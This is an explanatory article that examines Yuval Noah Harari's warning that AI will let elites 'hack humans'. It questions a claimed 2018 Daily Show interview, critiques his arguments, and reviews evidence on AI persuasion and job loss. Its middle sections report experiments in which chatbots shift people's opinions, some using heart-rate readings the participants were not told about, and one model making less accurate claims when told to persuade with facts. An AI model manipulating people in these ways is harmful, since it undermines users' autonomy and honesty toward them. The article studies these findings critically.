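# Yuval Noah Harari, The Daily Show and the warning that AI will let elites "hack humans"

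## Harari, the 2018 book and the record of the Daily Show interview

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and bestselling author of books about the human past and future. In 2018, while promoting *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology would together let governments, companies and small elites "hack" human beings. According to one account, he gave this warning in an interview that year with the comedian Trevor Noah, then host of the American television programme *The Daily Show*. There is good evidence that Harari was talking about hackable humans that autumn, but only weak evidence that he did so with Noah on the programme that year.

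Harari uses "hacking a human being" to mean knowing a person well enough, from data and from biology, to predict, manipulate or replace that person's decisions. The biological information comes from biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as heart rate, eye movement or brain activity. He calls people "hackable animals" because he thinks outsiders can model and steer their choices in this way. A digital dictatorship is a regime that uses mass data and AI to monitor and steer its whole population. Harari's other well-known phrase, the "useless class", refers to people who, because of AI, have no economic or political value to the system. He uses it to describe how the system would treat these people and does not judge their moral worth.

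Harari trained as a medievalist and military historian, and his 2002 Oxford doctorate was about war and personal identity in the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. He is now a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Sapiens* (2011), the book that made him famous, grew out of his undergraduate lectures. *Homo Deus* (2015) continued its history of humanity into the future, and *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks that ends with AI.

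### The book and its publicity tour

*21 Lessons*, which is about the present, came out in English on 30 August 2018, between those last two. KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco, interviewed Harari about it. *Yuval Harari’s '21 Lessons For The 21st Century'* (2018), the station's page for the interview, describes the book as a plea for people to address their most pressing problems. In the station's summary of Harari, the chief problem may be the convergence of biotechnology and AI, which has turned humans into "hackable animals". The interview ran 52 and a half minutes and included listeners' questions. KQED (2018) gave the original air date as 12 September when it repeated the interview.

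Six days before that, on 6 September, Harari was on the Boston public radio station WBUR with the presenter Meghna Chakrabarti. The introduction on WBUR's *Historian Yuval Harari's 21 Issues Facing The 21st Century* (2018) begins "From hacking to terrorism" and calls for "a radical rethink of everything". KQED's page is better evidence, because this wording is the station's and "hacking" could mean breaking into computers. WBUR also printed an extract from the book, which Spiegel & Grau, an imprint of Random House, had published in the United States. The television journalist Christiane Amanpour interviewed Harari in October.

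KQED's summary, which has a firm date, includes the idea that technology makes human beings hackable, but it does not identify a government, company or elite as the hacker. Evidence for that half of the warning has to come from Harari's own longer writing and remarks.

### The guest lists

*The Daily Show* is a satirical news programme on the cable channel Comedy Central. Trevor Noah hosted it from September 2015 to 8 December 2022. In 2018 it usually ran from Monday to Thursday and drew between about 640,000 and just over a million American viewers. A typical episode ended with a guest promoting a film, record, campaign or book. Harari would have fitted in easily, since serious non-fiction writers appeared regularly. One of them, Dan Harris, who discussed a book on meditation in January 2018, had the same American imprint as Harari.

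Yet Harari is missing from the list of that year's broadcasts, which names a guest for every episode from 2 January to 19 December and, in most cases, the work the guest came to promote. The heading gives a total of 155 episodes, but the list has 159 dated entries, partly because three episode numbers occur twice. A separate listing of the season that ended on 27 September 2018 also omits Harari.

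The programme broadcast 51 episodes between its summer break and the end of the year, none with Harari as a listed guest. An interview would have made most sense around the book's publication, but the programme was on break then. It returned on 4 September, and thirteen episodes followed before the end of the month. Noah's guest was the actor Maggie Gyllenhaal on 6 September, the day of the WBUR conversation, and Anna Kendrick on the 12th, the day of KQED's. The activist DeRay Mckesson, the White House reporter April Ryan and the chef José Andrés all came that month with new books, and Bill Gates came on the 26th to talk about his foundation's work. Later in the autumn Noah talked to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson about science and the military, and to the journalist Bob Woodward about the Trump White House.

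Harari's absence from the guest columns is fairly strong evidence that he did not give a main studio interview in 2018, but weaker evidence about any other appearance, because the columns leave out people whom the correspondents met in filmed segments. On 5 December 2018, for example, the correspondent Ronny Chieng talked to Gates about reinventing the toilet, but the only listed guest is the fashion designer Jeremy Scott. The summary of that episode does mention Gates, however, while no summary for 2018 mentions Harari.

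Online material is a bigger gap in the lists. The programme streamed parts of its live episodes on Facebook in 2018, and in March 2020 it made three episodes solely for its YouTube channel. A conversation released only on the web in 2018 could therefore be missing from a list of broadcasts. The lists do not rule out an interview, but a claim that relies on a web-only one would need the video as evidence.

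It is also possible that Noah did interview Harari on the programme, but in another year. Harari is not among the guests of 2017, 2019 or 2020, nor among those from January to early May 2021 or from January to June 2022. This leaves the period from Noah's arrival to the end of 2016, the rest of 2021, and Noah's last months in 2022. An interview in one of those periods would not have been part of the publicity tour for *21 Lessons* that makes 2018 sound plausible.

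### The appearances of 2024

Harari's documented appearances on *The Daily Show* both date from after Noah's departure. He was on with Chieng on 5 March 2024 and with Jordan Klepper, another of the programme's regulars, on 9 September 2024. Then in October 2024 Noah interviewed him after all, on Noah's own podcast, *What Now?*

Each part of the attribution therefore has some basis in fact. Harari promoted a book in 2018 with talk of hackable humans, he has been on *The Daily Show*, and he has had a long conversation with Trevor Noah, but the dates do not match. Someone who half remembered the podcast and a clip from the television programme could easily have merged them and attached the result to the 2018 book. The name "Noah", which both men share, probably added to the confusion. This is a guess about how the attribution arose.

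The programme's episodes offer some support for the guess, because Noah repeatedly covered related subjects without Harari. On 5 March 2018 he did a segment on the drawbacks of artificial intelligence in everyday life. Later that month he explained the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In July 2018 the journalist Annie Lowrey discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that its supporters often present as an answer to automation. Guests in 2019 included Rutger Bregman, another popular historian with a book about the future, and Anand Giridharadas, who attacked elites who claim to be changing the world in his book *Winners Take All*. A viewer could well remember Noah discussing data, AI, jobs and the powerful with an author from those years, but none of this is evidence that the author was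 Harari.

The year also affects how people read the warning. ChatGPT was released more than four years after September 2018, and by 2024 most people who heard the word "AI" would have thought of a chatbot. Anyone who dated a remark from one of the 2024 conversations to 2018 would credit Harari with foresight he may not have had. Readers who take a 2018 remark as a comment on chatbots would give it a meaning he did not have in mind.

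The wording needs as much care as the dating, especially because people have since shared edited clips in which Harari seems to recommend what he was warning against. He may have used the words "elites" and "hack" in front of Noah at some point before 2024, but only a recording or transcript could show that. Without one, no sentence about hacking humans belongs in quotation marks as something Harari told Noah on *The Daily Show*, even if it sounds like him.

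## What "hacking humans" means and whether the argument holds

Harari gave his most compact account of hacking humans in a speech at the World Economic Forum (WEF) in Davos, Switzerland, on 23 January 2020. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), he says that a system which understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and "ultimately make decisions for us". He presents these as successive steps, but they have different requirements. A streaming service predicts when it guesses which film a viewer will pick, and it manipulates if it uses that guess to keep the viewer watching when they meant to go to bed. A bank's algorithm that refuses a loan makes a decision, which requires authority from the bank but no insight into the applicant's mind. Evidence that machines can do one of these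 things is therefore not evidence that they can do the others.

A thief who breaks into someone's phone has not hacked the owner, in Harari's sense, until the data yield a model of how the owner thinks. Hacking a person also does not require a brain implant. In a conversation with Google staff during his 2018 book tour, released on the company's podcast Talks at Google, Harari said that machines were learning to read a person's blood pressure from the face alone. He said most data about people still came "from the skin outwards", meaning their searches, purchases, movements and contacts. He expected the real revolution to come when sensors went under the skin.

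Ordinary advertising is harder to separate from hacking, and Harari's own examples add to the difficulty. On writer James Altucher's podcast in 2018, he listed Coca-Cola alongside Amazon, Google and the Russian, American and Chinese governments as "trying to hack you". If a soft-drink poster counts, hacking humans is as old as advertising and Harari's warning contains little that is new. A more useful distinction is that Harari's hacker has a model of one particular person and corrects it as that person responds, whereas a poster is the same for everyone.

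### The formula

In Davos, Harari condensed the idea into the formula B × C × D = AHH. B stands for knowledge of biology, C for computing power and D for data, and their product, AHH, is the ability to hack humans.

Because the three quantities are multiplied, one factor close to zero pulls the whole result close to zero, however large the others are. If they were added together, a secret police with enormous files could make up for having no computers. Harari gives roughly this explanation of why the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack humans, saying that nobody then understood biology well enough or had the computing power. He made a similar point about biology at Google. If humans were transcendent souls and not animals, he said, even the most developed AI in the world would not have mattered much, because it could not have replaced teachers or doctors or even driven a car safely among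 pedestrians.

The formula is still a slogan, because none of its three factors has a unit, AHH has no scale, and Harari gives no reason to think that doubling the data would double the ability rather than add a little to it. It does roughly predict that a system with almost no biological knowledge of a person will have almost no power over that person. Recent experiments with chatbots count against that prediction.

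### A worked example

One of Harari's examples at Google was sexual orientation, which he thought a machine could tell from tiny movements of the eyes and mouth. A teenager who has not yet worked out that he is gay might watch videos on a phone whose camera records where his eyes rest and for how long. A model trained on the gaze patterns of people who stated their orientation could then estimate how likely he is to be gay. The company that owns the model would have a guess about his orientation before he does. It could use the guess to choose his advertisements, or pass it to a government that punishes homosexuality.

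A model can be right about most teenagers and still be wrong about most of those it flags as gay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 teenagers in every 1,000 are gay, and that the model is right about 90% of them and about 90% of the rest. It flags 45 of the 50, but it also flags 95 of the other 950, so fewer than a third of the 140 teenagers it flags are gay. Such errors matter little to an advertiser but can seriously harm a teenager whom the police wrongly pick out, so an inaccurate model may do more harm than an accurate one. The company would also need to know how to change what the boy does, which it can't learn from the score.

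### Are choices just biochemistry?

The argument behind the slogan runs roughly like this:

1. Human choices come from biochemical processes.
2. Outsiders with enough data and computing power can model these processes better than the person can.
3. Whoever has such a model can steer the person's choices.
4. This power will gather in a few hands, and the people who hold it could also use biotechnology to upgrade themselves.

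Harari defends the first premise by arguing against free will. He said at Google that scientists have found only deterministic and random processes, and that neither amounts to freedom. Nobody could exactly predict a robot whose decisions depended on the decay of a piece of uranium, but the robot would not be free. He accepts that humans have a will and make choices, but says they do not choose their will, because it depends on genes, hormones, society and much else.

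Many philosophers would accept nearly all of this and still believe in free will. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be both caused and free. For David Hume, people are free when they can act as they will, whatever made them will it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that it also matters whether people want to have the desires that move them. An addict who hates the craving is less free than someone who is content with what they want, although both have brains made of the same chemicals. On this view, the uranium robot is unfree because it has no desires to endorse or reject, and Harari's choice between law and chance does not settle whether a person is free. A columnist at Fair Observer objects that Harari passes judgment on unsettled metaphysical questions, which seems fair. In *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, the philosopher Nick Zangwill disputes Harari's separate claim that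 liberal rights are a myth, and grounds them in human nature. If he is right, those rights do not depend on findings about neurons.

Harari could accept all of this and keep most of his argument, which only needs choices to have causes that an outsider can detect and influence. Compatibilists agree that they do. They also have a better account of what is wrong with hacking. A company that plants a desire the person would reject on reflection takes away the freedom Frankfurt described, whereas if nobody was ever free, it is hard to say what the victim has lost. Harari's practical advice, to get to know yourself before somebody else does, makes more sense on the compatibilist view. In any case, he cares less about the metaphysics than about the technology. In the interview available as ServiceSpace's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, he says that believing in free will did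 people little harm in earlier centuries because nobody had the means to exploit the mistake.

### Can outsiders know a person better?

Darshana Narayanan, a biologist with a doctorate from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, attacks the second premise in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022). Her main target is the biometric bracelet, which in the Davos version detects anger in a North Korean twenty years from now as he claps and smiles at the leader's speech. He is in the gulag the next day. Narayanan answers that nobody can infer an emotion from the body without knowing the context. A pounding heart may come from fear, love or caffeine, and people and cultures differ in how they interpret and show what they feel. She argues that more sensors or cameras trained on the face would not solve this. She adds that living things keep changing their own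 surroundings, as a beaver does when its dam creates a lake, which makes it nearly impossible for an algorithm to predict whom people will love or whether they will commit a crime.

The point about context is right, but Harari's scenario includes some context. The regime knows which speech is on the radio and can compare one listener with thousands of others hearing the same sentence. On a single evening it could not tell anger at the leader from anger at a neighbour. Over a year of speeches it might, and a dictator may not care much about the difference. Narayanan also worries about algorithms that are wrong but still have authority over, for instance, who is employable or who is a security risk. That danger is real, but like the bank's loan decision, it does not require anyone to know the person well.

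The best-known evidence that machines can infer personal traits comes from Facebook likes. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of digital methods in psychology, describes a study of more than 58,000 users in which Michal Kosinski and colleagues correctly predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in over 80% of cases. Their predictions of personality were less accurate, with correlations of between 0.29 and 0.43 with scores on a standard questionnaire. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even a correlation of 0.40 means they share only 16%.

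In a famous 2015 follow-up, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a computer judged people's personalities from their likes more accurately than their friends did. They used a regression method that gives each like a weight and drops the uninformative ones, and tested it on people whose data they hadn't used to fit the weights. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* later reused their predictions for 9,327 users.

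These comparisons treated each person's own questionnaire as the correct answer, so they can show that a computer's judgments are more accurate than those of friends, or even match people's knowledge of themselves, but not that they exceed it. Testing Harari's claim requires an outcome that people are bad at predicting about themselves. The 2015 study had a little evidence of this kind, since the computer's scores predicted some life outcomes better than the questionnaires did. This is modest support for the second premise, and it concerns broad traits, not the particular decisions that Harari talks about.

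### Does knowing people help to steer them?

The third premise is the easiest to test. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short online debates with 900 participants on subjects such as school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent was told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. That figure is a change in odds, not a share of people. Excluding ties, the personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same facts.

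This looks like hacking in Harari's sense, and Salvi and colleagues at first credited the personal data, because GPT-4 with the data also appeared to beat GPT-4 without it. That comparison contained a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*), so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. Even after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation, although the comparison behind that figure also replaces a human with a machine.

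Much larger experiments give firmer evidence that personalising adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Researchers measured how far participants' agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Of three ways of personalising, the simplest put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, and the others trained the system on such data together with nine demographic and political details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence did far more, raising the effect from 8.34 points under a plain instruction to persuade to 10.60. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was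 associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Yet one version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information, with 62% of its claims accurate, against 78% under other instructions.

Some of the same researchers tested this explanation directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which matched AI against several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and still beat them by 4.1 after they had trained against it. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the trained debaters disappeared.

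Some evidence supports the other side. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a set of seven sub-studies, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality or moral values shifted attitudes and intentions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reasonably argues that a persuader who can tailor messages has all the options of one who can't, and more, so the interesting question is which kinds of tailoring work and how well. So far, tailoring to demographic details and stated opinions has added little.

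None of these experiments took readings from the body, which is where Harari expects the revolution. The closest test of his scenario is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, which the participants learned only halfway through. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%).

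That is a large difference, but the readings may not be the reason for it. The chatbot that had them was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the comparison chatbot had neither the readings nor the instruction. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which could be persuasive regardless of the person's pulse. In a preliminary trial, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the system had both data and instruction, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. A good control would be to give the chatbot someone else's heartbeat data. If it persuaded just as well, the person's own biology would not explain the effect. Until someone tries this on a larger sample, the result is little more than a reason to take Harari's scenario seriously.

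So most of the measured persuasion came from the volume of claims and from how developers trained and instructed the models, and only a small part came from personal data. This fits poorly with Harari's formula, since systems with almost no biological knowledge of their listeners shifted their views by ten points or more. It isn't especially reassuring, because it means AI can steer people without first hacking them in his sense.

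The effects also faded more than the word "hack" suggests. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Warnings also help somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of their 2,144 American participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced its effect by 28%. Harari could fairly reply that he was describing a system that accompanies people all day for years, and that a 15-minute conversation is a poor test of it.

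### Who would hold the power?

The fourth premise is about politics. The standfirst of *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*, warns that AI will concentrate power further "among a small elite if we don't take steps to stop it". In Davos, Harari applied this to countries, and imagined someone in San Francisco or Beijing who knows every politician's illnesses, affairs and corrupt deals. Such a person would certainly have power over the politicians, but that is blackmail, which doesn't require a model of anyone's brain. The elite he warns about may also be hacked. He told his audience that the rich would not be safe, citing the way Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else.

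The main objection is that persuasive AI may spread beyond elites. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and had a second system pick its most persuasive replies. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model. Charities, activists and extremists could all use such tools. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that even with equal access, the companies that build the leading models can decide which positions those models will argue for. A persuasive model is also of little use to someone who cannot get it in front of people, and a handful of platforms control much of the access to audiences.

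The idea that elites would upgrade themselves has much less support. When Harari discussed enhancement at Google, he was talking about workers and soldiers, whom companies and armies might make more intelligent and decisive at the cost of compassion. He repeated the worry about compassion in Davos and added that it was "not a prophecy". Narayanan objects that genes do not work like switches. Low activity of the gene MAO-A is linked to aggression, for example, but children who have it very often thrive in loving homes. Harari could answer that enhancement need not be genetic, but he would then have to name a method that works. His warning about concentrated power does not depend on the upgrade, because a company that owns the models and the platforms has an advantage even if its directors are not enhanced.

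Narayanan also makes a political charge, that Harari helps the companies he warns about by telling people that algorithms know them better than they know themselves. She prefers the account of the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, who treats surveillance for profit as a business model that people invented and can fight. Harari did say, both at Google and in Davos, that technology is never deterministic, so calling him a fatalist is too strong. The charge that he gives these companies free publicity is harder to dismiss, because a firm that sells targeted persuasion would like its customers to believe that personal data are worth much more than 0.43 points.

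## The "useless class" and the evidence on jobs

Harari's idea of a useless class describes people from whom companies and governments no longer want anything. This differs from hacking humans, since a company or government that does so still wants something from them, such as their money, votes or labour.

The term comes from *Homo Deus*, which came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in September 2016. An extract from the book, *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), describes people without "economic, political or even artistic value" who would be not just unemployed but unemployable. Harari was more tentative on stage. Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, heard him open the book's world tour in London and, in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, quotes him as calling the rise of the two classes "a distant possibility". According to The Jewish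 Independent's *The future according to Yuval Harari* (2018), by the spring of 2018 he had told the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman that automation could create a "global useless class", just as the Industrial Revolution had created the working class. The chapter on work in *21 Lessons*, published that August, argues that AI will create new jobs but probably destroy more, as summarized in Shortform's commercial guide to the book, *The Rise of the Useless Class*.

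In his 2020 Davos speech, Harari added that these people would not be useless to their friends and family. He makes no such qualification in the extract from *Homo Deus*, where he writes that they "contribute nothing to the prosperity, power and glory of society". That is false of many people without a job, such as someone who gives up work to look after a parent with dementia. He also asks there what is so sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days on artificial experiences. He is describing a threat to the liberal belief in human worth, but the wording is his own. Calling the term dehumanising is therefore a fair criticism of his language in 2016, but a less fair criticism of the idea.

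The useless class also differs from the unemployed and from an exploited working class. An unemployed welder may find work when the economy picks up. A nineteenth-century mill worker was badly exploited, but the owner needed somebody at the loom, so the workers could strike. People whom nobody needs have no such leverage, which is the best reason for Harari's claim in Davos that it is much worse to be irrelevant than to be exploited. The claim is convincing about bargaining power but less so about how well people live. A person with a secure income and no job is surely better off than a child in a Victorian mill, though whether that income stays secure is a political question.

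### Can machines take over thinking?

In London, Harari said that machines had steadily replaced physical work and pushed people into mental work, and that they were now replacing mental work too. *Homo Deus* argues that organisms are algorithms and that a calculation gives the same result whether it is done with beads or silicon, so there is no reason to think that machines will never match what people do. Even if this is right, it shows only that machines could do the work in principle, and employers also want to know when they could do it and at what price.

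Harari's point about specialisation is stronger. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and use medicinal herbs. A taxi driver or a cardiologist has a much narrower job, and an AI needs to beat them only at that job.

He also relied on a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Harari gave their figures as the probability that people would lose their jobs by 2033: 99% for telemarketers, 97% for cashiers and 0.7% for archaeologists. But Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs computers could technically do, and did not try to estimate how many would be lost.

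Harari looks more right each year about AI's technical ability. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But freelance projects come with a finished brief, while much of a salaried job is working out what the brief should be. The index also has little bearing on cashiers, chefs and bus drivers, who were prominent in Harari's list.

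Economists' main objection is that automation does more than replace workers. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), an analysis from the French finance ministry, explains that AI can take over some people's tasks but can also make workers more productive and so raise the demand for labour. Harari accepts that new professions have always replaced old ones, but says this is not a law of nature. He sees the problem as creating jobs "that humans perform better than algorithms".

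That standard is too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system earns its owner $500 an hour designing medicines or $60 an hour keeping accounts, and that a human bookkeeper does $30 worth of accounts in an hour. The machine is better at both, but an owner with only one system should keep it on medicines and hire the bookkeeper. People can therefore have jobs even if machines do everything better, so long as machines are scarce. But if anyone can rent a second system for $1 an hour, a bookkeeper who does half as much work can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. So the economists have a good answer to Harari's reasoning, but his conclusion would still follow if computing became cheap enough.

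### Can people retrain in time?

Harari doubts that a 40-year-old cashier or insurance agent could become a designer of virtual worlds, and says anyone who did might have to start again within ten years. He writes that many people, perhaps most, may be unable to keep retraining.

Research by the consultancy McKinsey gives Harari some support. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid 40% of the wage scale, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the upper 40%, so a typical move would be into a better-paid occupation. These are projections by a firm that sells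 advice on such changes.

Yet the same researchers find that all of these workers have some route into growing jobs. One large barrier is that roughly 85% of those jobs require a credential or certificate. A 50-year-old who cannot afford two years without pay to get a nursing licence is in real difficulty because of a lack of money and time. Governments and employers can supply both, so this problem differs from the one in *Homo Deus*, where people are simply unable to keep up.

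### Do people who don't work lose political power?

Someone in the London audience evidently liked the prospect of football, travel and poetry. According to Smith, Harari answered that "once you lose economic power you lose political power".

The obvious reply is that votes do not depend on productivity. Pensioners produce little that the market pays for, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of them. But pensioners worked for decades, and nearly everyone expects to become one. A group that had never worked, and that working voters did not expect to join, might get less sympathy.

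Harari could also say that mass voting rights developed in states that needed mass armies and mass labour. He pointed out in London that armies of millions were giving way to small groups of specialists with drones. Political scientists have made a related argument that rulers of oil states can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. These arguments don't show that an established democracy would take the vote away from people without jobs, so Harari's "once you lose" makes a serious risk sound automatic. They do suggest that people without jobs would be less able to resist if a government tried, and in a dictatorship those people would have neither votes nor the power to strike.

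### What Harari proposes

According to Shortform, the remedies in *21 Lessons* include a safety net for workers between jobs and new systems to cope with the unemployment that remains. Harari also discusses universal basic income and asks whom "universal" would cover. If automation enriches California and destroys textile jobs in Bangladesh, a truly universal income would require American taxpayers to support Bangladeshis, and he doubts that they will.

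Harari has said different things about how people would live without work. In London he asked where the meaning was in a life of leisure. In a later essay for *The Guardian*, *The meaning of life in a world without work*, he argues that only some ideologies make work essential to meaning, and says that English country squires, ultra-Orthodox Jews and children have found plenty of meaning without a job. These examples address the worry that people without work would be bored, but not the worry that they would be powerless, since the squires owned the land and children depend on adults who love them.

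Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, has a better answer to the problem of power. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes his proposal to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services, and to prioritise full employment over cash payments. He favours this approach because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. A cash payment replaces a lost wage, but the recipient cannot threaten to take their labour elsewhere. Public jobs would restore some of that leverage, provided the work is needed and the government doesn't treat it as charity.

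### What has happened to jobs so far

There is no mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), although hiring had stalled. This is weaker evidence against Harari than it looks, because the rate counts only people who are looking for work, and people whom no employer wants may well stop looking.

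Payroll records avoid this difficulty because they count jobs directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%.

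Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs.

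Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of this, but nobody can yet say how much.

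Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found something similar in France in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively, and firms that used AI heavily did not employ significantly fewer people than others. Some of the drop in hiring may therefore come from young workers staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer vacancies.

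Canada does not fit the pattern. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports a Statistics Canada study that found "no broad evidence" of a substantial fall in hiring because of AI. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs that AI could most easily take over. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing explanations. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting into highly exposed occupations, but they measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

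The largest figure in this debate, the number of "missing" white-collar jobs, is also the least certain. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, got about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the growth of 2015 to 2019 instead. Both figures measure the gap between actual employment and a projected trend, not the number of people out of work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Harari's warning gets better support from Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), which points out that output in the main white-collar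 sectors kept growing while their employment shrank.

People who miss out on such jobs may still find other work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop has lost a great deal but is still employable. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares the damage to that of graduating into a major recession. People who graduated into past recessions mostly caught up over about ten years, but an economic recovery helped them, and AI will not go away as a recession does.

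Harari was worried about different workers: cashiers, insurance agents and, in Davos, a 50-year-old truck driver, whose skills would become obsolete when they were too old to learn new ones. So far experienced workers have fared well, and those who have had difficulty are educated people in their early twenties, who have the most time to retrain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from years of practice.

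That could lead to Harari's result in a different way. If employers stop hiring beginners, they never get the practice that protects their older colleagues. But workers who were 22 when ChatGPT came out are now at most about 27, and in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) the ADP researchers say they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. To show that a permanent useless class had formed, researchers would have to follow the same people into their thirties and find that employers still had no use for them at a wage they could live on.

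## How the phrase spread and how it was misquoted

Harari was talking about hacking humans eighteen months before *21 Lessons* came out, and the idea behind the phrase is older. *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution* (Philps, 2015) reports his prediction that human bodies and minds would be the most important products of the 21st century. He repeated this on 27 February 2017 at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, and added that people were learning "how to hack organisms, and in particular how to hack humans". In the transcript, *Homo Deus* (Carnegie Council, 2017), he immediately turns to engineering and manufacturing people, so hacking here was a step towards redesigning them.

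His examples of surveillance came later in the talk. He said an Amazon Kindle with face recognition and body sensors could learn from a reader's reactions to *War and Peace* how to manipulate that person's emotions. Facebook could in principle decide an American election if it knew which 100,000 people in Pennsylvania were undecided and what to say to each of them. When someone asked about repression, he described the bracelet that detects a North Korean's anger, an example he used again in Davos three years later. As an existing example, he cited Israel, his own country, which was running an "algorithmic occupation" of the Palestinians, in which software searched phone calls and drone footage for any break in a person's routine.

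### Davos in 2018 and 2020

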